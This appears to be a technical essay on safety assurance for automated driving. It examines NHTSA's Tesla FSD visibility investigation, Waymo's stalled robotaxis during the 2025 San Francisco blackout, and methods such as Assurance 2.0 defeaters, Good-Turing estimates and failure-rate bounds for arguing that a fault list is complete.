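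NHTSA's own list has gaps too. In item 8, NHTSA requests the maximum distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, but it omits airborne dust, one of the three conditions in the original crashes. It defines reduced visibility as something the car "cannot clear" and notes that wipers and headlights may deal with ordinary rain and darkness, but it doesn't specify whether the spray behind a lorry counts.

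NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) included a crash in the investigation if FSD had been engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The 2026 letter also shortens this period to 15 seconds, so a crash 20 seconds after the driver took over in thick fog would no longer count.

Other requests concern how Tesla built the detector. Item 15 covers the size of the data sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and the counts of correct and incorrect detections. Good results on fog, glare and dust would not establish that the detector recognises smoke, because training on one kind of image corruption often does not carry over to another. Item 16 covers changes that Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and any loss of correct detections that came with them. From these answers, NHTSA could tell whether Tesla had reduced unnecessary braking by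 making the detector less sensitive.

NHTSA raised a more basic problem in its 2024 letter, writing that drivers may not know they are responsible for choosing FSD's operational design domain. SMIRK's developers could exclude fog by never simulating it, but with FSD the exclusion works only if the driver knows about it and acts on it. Item 12 of the later letter lists public statements that might mislead drivers, including a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's website does state in a footnote that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

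### Tesla's answers

Most of Tesla's account is confidential. With its first reply to the investigation, Tesla filed a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), seeking protection "in perpetuity" for the marked material. Tesla argued that disclosure would help competitors improve their technology and that "nefarious actors" could use the material to smear its brand. A similar *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data on 22 reported incidents, and another *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight.

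On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described a camera capability called "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA, Tesla said this eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Even if it does, glare is only one of the three conditions in the original crashes. The other two, fog and dust, scatter or block light before it reaches the camera, and better processing can't recover the lost light.

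The answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the 24 items to 23 September, including those on the crash data and the driver alerts. Item 7 remained due in August. No public copy of Tesla's answer has been found, but Tesla may still have met the deadline.

The extension also covered "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had given NHTSA during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek thinks it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects things cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess, but the only public evidence for it is the document's title.

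The Washington Post sued for the release of certain Tesla safety records. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge accepted that crash narratives and the hardware and software versions were confidential, but could not conclude that NHTSA had shown harm from releasing data on the operational design domain. Those data may be the most useful of the records for working out the limits of a system's safety argument, so the ruling may eventually make part of the fault scope easier to see.

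Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash on 13 October 2026, describes the engineering analysis as still under way. No recall or closure appears to have followed.

Tesla's plans for robotaxis make the detector's coverage more important, because there will be no driver to notice fog that it misses. A yellow message on the screen is also not enough without a driver, so the detector has to make the car slow down or stop. In *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), NHTSA asked whether Tesla uses a safety case for its robotaxis, which parts of the operational design domain the system monitors by itself, and whether it treats fog that appears during a ride differently from fog present at the start. The public has not seen Tesla's answers in full. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records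 that Tesla's reply to a later set of questions on the subject is entirely confidential.

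## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat. When it is unclear how a car should proceed, the car can send a request to a remote-assistance agent, a person elsewhere who replies with guidance. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars sent requests faster than its agents could answer them, and some cars waited in the road.

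Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals. Its cars treat them as four-way stops and sometimes request an agent's confirmation that it is safe to go. Three days later, Waymo reported in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

### From the first dark signal to the end of service

Waymo gave its fullest account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of two state agencies that issue permits for robotaxis. According to the filing (Waymo, 2026), several quiet hours passed before requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume at about 5 pm. Agents took longer to respond, and some cars remained stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except in areas still without power.

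City records show problems with Waymo's cars before 5 pm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency management departments, reports that the first firefighters to reach the substation, at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the emergency management department, later testified that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo may still be right that its cars were crossing dark signals without much difficulty at that stage, since the car could have been blocking traffic for another reason.

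By early evening, Mayor Daniel Lurie was texting locations of stranded cars to Waymo's co-chief executive, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First traffic signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters at the substation have to move a Waymo car | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
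| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation surge | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold at 5:53 | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports to the city about robotaxis reach their peak | SFMTA |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's co-chief executive tells the mayor that all locations are clear | Mass Transit |

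Reports peaked after Waymo had suspended service. Some may have concerned cars that had already been stationary for a while. But the suspension only prevented new rides, and the cars still had to leave the streets. Those returning to a depot presumably met more dark traffic signals and sent more queries.

### What the numbers cover

Waymo says 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the CPUC's definition, a car "cannot proceed" without outside help. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited this figure at a hearing on 2 March 2026. Two other accounts of the hearing, KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describe the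 stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, which is almost twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area. The cars averaged just under two stops each, and since each stop lasted at least two minutes, they stood still for at least 53 hours in total.

Waymo points out that the count includes stops with other causes, such as congestion and erratic drivers. The count also leaves out every stop of less than two minutes. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), which competes with Waymo for passengers, objects to this because a shorter stop can also cause a long line of traffic when the signals are out.

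More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the rest, including some cars that had parked out of the way. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals, while SFCTA gives at least 63 and SFMTA says there may have been as many as 64. The sources disagree more about who moved the cars. Waymo knows of two that first responders moved, while SFMTA has records of at least four such incidents and thinks busy crews did not record others.

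Waymo has not published the number of requests, the response times or the number of cars that waited at dark signals. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that at a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. It released a few figures three weeks later. The best public evidence of delay comes from Waymo's hotline for first responders. SFMTA counted 31 calls from dispatchers, which lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. One call took 53 minutes. The hotline is separate from the agents who answer the cars, so these times do not measure how long a car waited, but they show that a second service was overloaded on the same evening.

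Mobile-network trouble may have added to the delays. Two days after the blackout, experts told Axios they suspected a loss of mobile service had cut the cars off from remote staff (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Waymo's blog post and filing mention only the volume of requests. Without figures for failed connections, nobody outside the company can tell how much network trouble contributed.

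### One cause and a shared fallback

A small team of remote agents can serve as a shared fallback for hundreds of cars if the cars need help at different times. This arrangement works badly in a common-cause failure, because all the cars need help at once.

Average rates don't show this difference. Suppose one in 1,000 of the signals a car encounters over a year is dark. That could mean a few broken signals every day, or a single blackout of almost nine hours that takes out every signal in the city, with all of them working the rest of the year. A team large enough to handle the daily failures would be far too small for the blackout.

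The following example is illustrative, and none of its figures are Waymo's. A fleet of 800 cars is driving through a blackout, and each car meets six dark signals an hour, which makes 4,800 encounters. If 10 per cent of them lead to a request and an agent needs 30 seconds for each, the work per hour is

4,800 × 0.10 × 30 seconds = 14,400 seconds,

which keeps four agents fully occupied. Now suppose the streets fill up and the junctions become harder to judge. The cars ask for help in 60 per cent of encounters, and an agent needs 90 seconds to assess each one. The work becomes

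4,800 × 0.60 × 90 seconds = 259,200 seconds,

enough to occupy 72 agents. The number of dark signals is the same in both cases. Six times as many requests, each taking three times as long, make 18 times the work.

Suppose the company has 20 agents on duty, five times as many as the easier case needs. They can answer 800 requests an hour, but at first the cars send 2,880. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest send only 800 requests an hour. Each car then gets one answer an hour, driving for about 17 minutes and standing still for the other 43, so about 580 of the 800 cars are stationary at any moment. The queue would reach half that size in roughly 12 minutes, which leaves managers little time to notice and react.

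Real agents might work faster under pressure, and a company might call in more of them. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 agents for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide in March 2026, although SFCTA says the company declined to give the ratio of agents to vehicles. If 70 is right, the harder case would keep all 70 agents busy with one city's cars.

The blackout also weakened the other means of clearing the streets. Waymo's facilities lost power. Emergency dispatchers received about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day, according to SFMTA, and the fire department received 58 per cent more, so the people who might have moved stranded cars were busier than usual. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that robotaxis were also blocking each other, and suggests that agents might have to free them in a particular order. He thinks this would be difficult if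 the company's system treats each car as independent.

### A scope for one car

A claim about a single car might be that, at a dark signal, it crosses safely or waits for confirmation. Every Waymo car could have satisfied this claim throughout the blackout, and the 7,000 crossings are fair evidence that most did. But the claim depends on an agent answering soon, and it assumes that waiting is harmless. Waiting is usually harmless when one car does it for ten seconds, but a photograph from the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance shows at least ten Waymo cars lined up on a single street that day.

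A fault hypothesis states which faults a system must tolerate and how many, so it would have to include the missing quantity, the number of cars in trouble at the same time. For a fleet, the entry "dark traffic signal" might become "every signal dark in a third of the city for ten hours, with 800 cars on the road". The developers would then have to test the agents, the hotline and the tow trucks along with the car.

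Waymo has published more than most of its competitors about how it argues for safety. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out how the company aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". The approach divides hazards into three categories, which Waymo's *A blueprint for AV safety* (2023) calls architectural, behavioral and in-service operational. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), the approach also emphasizes continuous assessment, in which confidence in the system's safety keeps growing during use.

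The hazard of an overloaded assistance team comes from running a service, so the approach seems to cover the blackout in its in-service operational category. It is unclear whether Waymo's own safety case included such an event, or for how many cars. Waymo doesn't mention a safety case in its answers to the CPUC's questions about the blackout, and it calls the circumstances "a novel challenge".

Its blog post suggests that the gap could have opened because the fleet outgrew an assumption that was once true. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now refining them "to match our current scale". In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, the company committed in 2020 to managing risk carefully as it grew, and to deciding on new environments and operating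 conditions only when its methods supported them. But adding cars on the same streets doesn't change the environment or, on an ordinary day, the operating conditions, so a review triggered only by those changes could miss the effect of a larger fleet.

According to KQED, Waymo claimed at the time of the hearing that its cars had 88 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. Even if that figure is right, it counts only these crashes, so it would not include an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late.

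### Was it a management failure?

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who helped write UL 4600, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not cope with so many cars needing help at once. He said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems.

The timeline mostly supports him. Waymo knew at noon that traffic signals were out and was recalling cars from about 3 pm, but it kept taking passengers until almost 6 pm. The hotline had also failed before. SFMTA says that on 8 June 2025 dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and that Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. Smith and a colleague had already called for emergency plans to account for remote assistants being overwhelmed, so this kind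 of event was foreseeable.

The cars' design also contributed. They sent queries about signals that, on Waymo's account, they could usually recognise as dead, and they could not detect that the whole district had lost power. A better manager would have limited the damage by stopping earlier, and a different rule for when to send queries would have reduced the surge of queries.

Waymo's remedies address both. It has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. According to Wang, Waymo's director of product management told the hearing that cars in a regional outage would not need to contact an agent about dark signals at all. In the illustrative example, cutting the share of encounters that lead to a request from 60 to 10 per cent would reduce the number of agents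 needed from 72 to 12, even at 90 seconds per request, so twenty agents could handle the load.

The change has a drawback, because the confirmation was a safeguard against entering a junction at the wrong moment. During the blackout, some people online described Waymo cars driving through dark junctions without stopping, according to a news report that the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance quotes. Nobody appears to have verified those accounts, but they describe what the confirmations were meant to prevent. Waymo would need evidence that its cars cross congested dark junctions safely without confirmations, and crossings from quieter hours would be weak evidence of that.

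The new alert is also specific to dead signals. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, wants the government to make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Such backup would help with a surge from any cause. Waymo said at the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers, according to KQED. It also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software.

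### Regulators and later jams

The CPUC and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said they were looking into the blackout, and the DMV was already drafting rules for remote drivers. In February, SFMTA asked the CPUC to work with the DMV on requiring emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, with exercises to test them. It also wanted companies to tell the city the number, duration and location of stops, so that planners could learn from them.

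According to KQED, a 2024 state law, AB 1777, already gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a telephone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. That limit is strict compared with a 53-minute call, but it covers only calls from first responders, not requests from cars, so a company could meet it while hundreds of cars were still waiting for an agent.

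Three days after that deadline, traffic from the Independence Day fireworks trapped dozens of Waymo cars, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the mayor took the matter to the state. Congestion was enough to affect many cars at once without any signal failure, and marking a region as blacked out would not have helped.

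The CPUC nevertheless approved a large expansion of Waymo's service in August. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, reports that the approval covers the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border, although Waymo planned to grow gradually. In November the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) connects that order with encounters in construction zones. The state does not appear to have penalized Waymo specifically for the blackout.

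Waymo has begun to suspend service earlier. When heavy rain flooded parts of the Bay Area on 18 November 2026, it had already reduced its fleet, and it paused service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction. Five days later, with more storms on the way, the company paused all service in San Francisco from 4 am, according to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026). This is close to what Koopman had recommended, and it reduces the number of cars that can get stuck. But it depends on a forecast, which isn't available for a substation fire or an earthquake.

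## Arguing that the fault list is complete enough

Every search for faults ends, often because of a deadline. The developers of the pedestrian detector then need reasons to think that any faults they missed add little risk. AMLAS calls for such a justification but does not specify how strong it must be. Engineers usually rely on an argument about how they searched, statistics from driving, and monitors that should detect wrong assumptions after release.

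### A claim about the list itself

In an ordinary assurance case, a missing fault leaves no gap for a reviewer to notice. Assurance 2.0, a stricter method of building such cases, gives the reviewer something to attack. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, attach a "side-claim" to steps that split a claim into smaller ones. If the step argues over hazards, the side-claim is that the developers have identified all of them and considered them both individually and in combination. The logic is

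(side-claim AND all sub-claims) ⇒ parent claim.

For the detector, the sub-claims are the test results for each fault on the list F, and the side-claim is that F contains every fault and condition that matters. If the side-claim is unsupported, so is the parent claim, even when every test passes.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers might support the side-claim with evidence that they diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. Such evidence shows how carefully people looked, which is only indirectly related to what they missed. A diligent FMEA of SMIRK would probably still have omitted the lorry behind the car. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) that conditions like this side-claim, including assumptions about scope and completeness, are often the main source of residual doubt.

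Their rule is that developers may stop once the case is *indefeasible*, which means the developers have considered all credible doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that could change the decision. This does not require certainty, but it depends heavily on which doubts count as credible. Before anyone had seen the detector miss a man carrying a mattress, a reviewer who raised the possibility might have struggled to get it taken seriously.

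Assurance 2.0 records a specific doubt as a defeater. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A video of the detector missing a woman in salt spray would rebut the claim that it copes with winter roads. Finding out that the team recorded all its test images in June would undercut that claim. Bloomfield and colleagues give untreated hazards as one example of a source of doubt, and they held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates.

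### One defeater from start to finish

Suppose the detector's developers have listed 20 faults and conditions and tested each one alone. A reviewer attaches a defeater to the side-claim: "The detector may miss a pedestrian when the lens is partly blocked and the sun is low, even if it would find that pedestrian under either condition alone." Until somebody investigates, Assurance 2.0 treats the side-claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported. It does not treat them as false, because a reason to doubt a claim does not necessarily disprove it.

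The team tests the combination and the detector misses most pedestrians. The defeater is now *sustained*, so the developers have to change the case, the car or both. They retrain the network to recognise people from a smaller part of their outline and repeat the original tests. They also test all 190 pairs on the list, and the detector meets its threshold for each pair. The original objection no longer applies, but Bloomfield and Rushby would let the team keep it in the case, marked as addressed, so that a later assessor with the same worry can find the answer.

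The team has not tested any of the 1,140 sets of three. If each fault or condition is present on one trip in 1,000, and they are independent, the chance that some three coincide on a trip is about

1,140 × (10⁻³)³ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

Suppose the team's threshold for concern is 10⁻⁵ collisions per trip. Even if every such trip ended in a collision, the risk would be below the threshold, so the team proposes to accept the remainder as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby would call this doubt *minor*, meaning acceptable alone but possibly not in large numbers. They say ten such doubts might be acceptable but not 100. A *significant* doubt poses a risk above the threshold by itself, and developers have to eliminate or mitigate it.

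A second reviewer challenges the assumption that the problems are independent. One trip in 10,000 runs into a winter storm that coats the lens with salt, freezes the washer and fills the air with spray. That alone puts the chance of three problems at once at 10⁻⁴, ten times the threshold for concern. The team responds by keeping the cars off the road in such storms. The figure of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ still does not cover the risk from sets of three problems with a shared cause that nobody has thought of.

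### Scores that reward a short list

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposed numerical summary, the Baconian probability, written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters identified in the argument and x is the number the developers have resolved. A team that found 20 defeaters and resolved 18 would score 18|20. A team that found only five and resolved them all would score 5|5, which looks better even though the team may have searched less.

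Developers can also pad the count with weak objections. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes recording a rationale for each defeater, particularly when someone dismisses it. The record also states the assumptions behind the judgement, so that reviewers can reopen the question if an assumption stops being true. In the example, the card would list the assumption that the faults are independent, and the second reviewer would know to check it.

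Calculating confidence from the claims themselves creates a similar problem. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method included a cautious formula in which the doubt about a parent claim is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims beneath it. Suppose the developers are 99 per cent confident about 19 faults, 80 per cent confident about fog, and 90 per cent confident that the list is complete. The total doubt is

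19 × 0.01 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.49,

which leaves confidence of at least 51 per cent. If they delete fog from the list and change nothing else, the figure rises to 71 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby noticed this effect of removing part of an argument. They point out that the remaining claims would no longer be enough to prove the parent, so an honest assessor would also have to revise the side-claim. In their 2025 report they no longer recommend the formula for general use, and they offer a new method that takes account of why an argument has several sub-claims. They still assess the logic first and treat the numbers as an additional tool.

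### What a clean driving record can support

Driving provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's list. Suppose hazardous events happen independently at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in N hours is e^(−rN). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

e^(−rN) = 0.05, so r = 2.996/N ≈ 3/N.

If cars with the detector drive N hours in total without a hazardous event, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of such events is about 3/N per hour. For 500 cars that each drive 2,000 hours in a year, N is a million and the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. To reach 10⁻⁹ per hour, Kopetz's target for a critical service, the fleet would have to drive at that rate for 3,000 years without a hazardous event.

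Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n failure-free hours is about 50 per cent. This agrees with the 3/N bound. If an engineer initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, n hours without a failure imply both a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 3/n and an even chance of another n failure-free hours.

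They argue that aircraft makers escape the limit by starting with justified confidence in the software. If developers are 95 per cent confident that it contains no critical faults, n clean hours make another 10n clean hours likely. A simple version of the calculation shows how. Let x be the chance that a system with a critical fault survives the first n hours. The chance that the system under test survives another 10n is then

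(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x),

which is never less than about 0.96, whatever x is. But the chance was already at least 0.95 before the test, so most of the assurance comes from the prior confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby have conventional software in mind here and deal with machine learning elsewhere. Developers of a network that misses seven pedestrians in every 100 would find it hard to justify 95 per cent confidence that it has no dangerous weakness.

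The 3/N bound also depends on how a developer counts the hours. Summer driving provides little evidence about salt and low winter sun. Retraining changes the detector, so hours from before the change may no longer apply. The hours also have to be independent, and 800 cars driving through the same ten-hour blackout do not provide 8,000 independent hours of experience with dark traffic signals. Finally, someone must notice each hazardous event, and there may be no record when a detector misses a pedestrian who steps back onto the kerb.

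### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

A clean record limits the total rate of hazardous events but gives no indication of how many kinds remain undiscovered. For that, engineers can use the Good-Turing estimate, which comes from I. J. Good's work on animal species and Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. If a log contains n events, and n₁ of them are of kinds that appear only once, then

P(the next event is of a new kind) ≈ n₁/n.

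Suppose the detector's developers log 200 events in which it missed a pedestrian for long enough that the driver intervened. They sort the events by cause, and 12 events have a cause that appears only once. The estimate is 12/200, or 6 per cent.

The estimate works because an event removed at random from the log can stand in for the next one to arrive. Twelve of the 200 events are singletons, the only ones of their kind in the log, so the next event should be of a new kind about 6 per cent of the time. With so few singletons, chance alone could easily move the estimate by two or three percentage points.

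This gives a rough estimate of how much hazardous behaviour remains unknown, a question that ISO 21448 leaves developers with. If the fleet logs one event every 1,000 hours, it should encounter a new kind of event about every 17,000 hours. That interval should lengthen as the log grows, and a developer could set a target for it before release.

The estimate assumes that past and future events are independent draws from the same mixture of conditions. A fleet that moves from Arizona to Norway will meet new kinds of event faster than an estimate from its log would predict. The estimate also depends on how the engineers define a kind, so they should fix the categories before they count. A single "glare" category for every sunlit miss will appear many times, but the number of singletons may rise if they separate sun ahead, sun in a mirror and sun on a wet road.

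Repairs can also distort the estimate. If the team successfully fixes each kind of problem the first time it appears, no kind appears twice and the estimate stays at 100 per cent. To get a usable count, the team would have to keep running the original detector on recorded images.

### When rare kinds carry most of the risk

Events of new kinds may cause most of the harm even if they are rare. Suppose events of known kinds each cause one unit of harm on average, because drivers and engineers have learned to expect them, while events of new kinds each cause 20. Using the estimate that 6 per cent of events are of new kinds, the average harm per event is 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 20 = 2.14 units, and new kinds contribute 56 per cent of it.

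In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Koopman argues that the real world may have so many kinds of rare surprise that driving a vehicle and fixing each failure can never make it safe enough. The table compares two hypothetical detectors with the same total rate of hazardous events. The developers drive with each detector for 20 million hours and perfectly fix every kind of problem the first time it appears.

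| | 10 kinds of event | 100,000 kinds of event |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each kind | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 100 billion hours |
| Total rate at the start | 1 per million hours | 1 per million hours |
| Kinds found and repaired | About 9 | About 20 |
| Total rate afterwards | 0.14 per million hours | 0.9998 per million hours |

The second team has repaired twice as many problems, but its repairs have made almost no difference. The team could have foreseen this from a Good-Turing estimate. Without repairs, each team would log about 20 events. About three of the first team's events would be singletons, giving an estimate of 14 per cent. Nearly all of the second team's events would be singletons, giving an estimate close to 100 per cent.

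Nobody knows which column is closer to real roads. The second is probably exaggerated, because one repair often helps with related problems. A network that learns to recognise people from part of their outline may handle mattresses, umbrellas and surfboards at once. But this isn't guaranteed, since Geirhos and colleagues' networks failed on a noise that looked much like one in their training data. Koopman concludes that vehicles must also be able to detect when they have encountered something unexpected.

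### From test results to a failure rate

Driving statistics do not show what happens inside the detector. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, tries to strengthen the argument by tracing how failures arise. He adapts the chain of fault, error and failure to functional insufficiencies. Limits in the training data or the network's design cause an insufficiency, a triggering condition turns it into a wrong output, and the output becomes a failure if later processing does not catch it.

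Burton starts with a contract. For every input that satisfies the assumptions, such as daylight and a clean lens, the output must satisfy the guarantees, such as finding each pedestrian within range. Nobody can check every input, so in practice the guarantees must hold with at least a set probability. Calculating that probability requires knowing how often each input occurs on the road, and Burton says developers can never know this perfectly for a system as complex as automated driving. As in the earlier fog example, the overall rate will be wrong if the mixture of conditions in the tests differs from the mixture on the road, even if the result for each condition is correct.

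Burton therefore combines four categories of evidence. Developers measure the failure rate directly, and they examine specific weaknesses, such as whether errors occur in succession or cluster in particular conditions. They assess how many of the remaining errors the system catches in operation, for example by comparing the camera with other sensors. They also justify design choices such as the training data. If the argument is still too weak, they improve the design or narrow the operating conditions and repeat the cycle.

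His worked example is a pedestrian detector. One cause of missed pedestrians is an incomplete specification, which leaves the network unable to generalise. At design time, the remedy is a more balanced training set, and developers measure how well it covers a model of the operating domain. In operation, the remedy is a comparison with other sensor data, and developers measure the share of errors it detects. Some entries have a remedy at only one stage, so a reviewer can see where the system has a single defence.

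This helps with completeness because engineers can work backwards from each type of error as well as forwards from a list of causes, but it can't supply a cause that nobody has considered. Burton also sets aside two questions that matter for fault scope. He leaves hardware and software faults in the computer that runs the network to functional safety standards, and he does not cover the argument that the assumptions are valid and stay valid in operation.

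Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, turn the mixture problem into a calculation. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, each meant to contain inputs with one correct answer. For cell i, let wᵢ be the probability that the next input falls there and eᵢ the chance that the network then gets it wrong. The overall chance of a wrong answer is

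w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₘeₘ.

They estimate the weights from data that should represent how people will use the system, and the error rates by making many small changes to inputs in each cell. In a simple example with two-dimensional points, they used 62,500 cells and estimated an error probability of 0.489 per cent, with a 97.5 per cent upper bound of 0.490 per cent. The bound appears to be this close to the estimate only because the calculation uses the variance where the formula has its square root. If the variance in their table is correct, the bound should be about 0.88 per cent.

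The treatment of unseen inputs matters more for the fault list. Most cells contain no recorded data, so nobody has supplied the correct answer for them. Dong and colleagues instead use the majority vote of the network's own answers, assuming that the network is usually right. Suppose the detector misses the man with the mattress in 90 per cent of the images in such a cell. The majority answer is then "no pedestrian", so the calculation treats the 10 per cent of images in which the detector found him as errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs another mechanism, such as human labelling, if the network performs that badly in some regions.

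Real photographs have far too many cells to examine, so they compress the images, estimate the weights there, and test a random sample of neighbourhoods around recorded images. The sample cannot include a situation absent from the records. Their case studies included a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground robot that recognised traffic signs. They argue from the safety of the whole vehicle down to its classifier, but call the case incomplete "horizontally" because they leave some claims beside that line of argument undeveloped, including where the detector places an object, how quickly it responds and whether it tracks the object over time. A detector that identifies every pedestrian correctly but half a second late could therefore score perfectly on their measure.

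### Watching the assumptions on the road

Developers who can't complete the list before release can still find out when an assumption behind it fails. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators for this purpose. Koopman ties each indicator to a claim in the safety case and sets a threshold that, if crossed, shows the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

The detector's safety case might claim at most one miss per 10,000 hours, where a miss is a person whom the radar has tracked but the detector overlooks. If the fleet reports five misses in the first 10,000 hours, the developers have a reason to act before a collision. They could also test the completeness claim directly by tracking how often events of unlisted kinds occur. But the count of misses would not include a pedestrian whom both the radar and the camera failed to detect.

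An indicator usually leads to a change in the design or the service, which may take weeks. Kopetz's "never-give-up" strategy applies when the fault hypothesis fails during operation. The system can no longer guarantee its service, but it should do what it can instead of shutting down. For instance, if interference disturbs every computer in a car at once, a fast restart may restore the brakes in time. In the pedestrian detector's case, the car might slow down gently and warn the driver when the camera and radar disagree in a way that no listed fault explains. The strategy has no guaranteed probability of success, so a safety case can't rely on it much.

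Littlewood and Rushby (2010) give the best theoretical support for monitors in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. One is complex and sometimes fails. The other is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail because of a design fault. If the complex channel fails on a fraction p of demands, and q is the probability that the simple one is imperfect, the chance that the system fails on a given demand is at most p × q. With p = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻², this bound is 10⁻⁵. It holds even if an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.

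The failure rates of two complex channels cannot be multiplied in the same way. Suppose two networks each miss 10 per cent of pedestrians in the hardest 1 per cent of scenes and none elsewhere. Each has a miss rate of 10⁻³. Even if their misses within the hard scenes are independent, both miss the same pedestrian with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ given by multiplying their miss rates.

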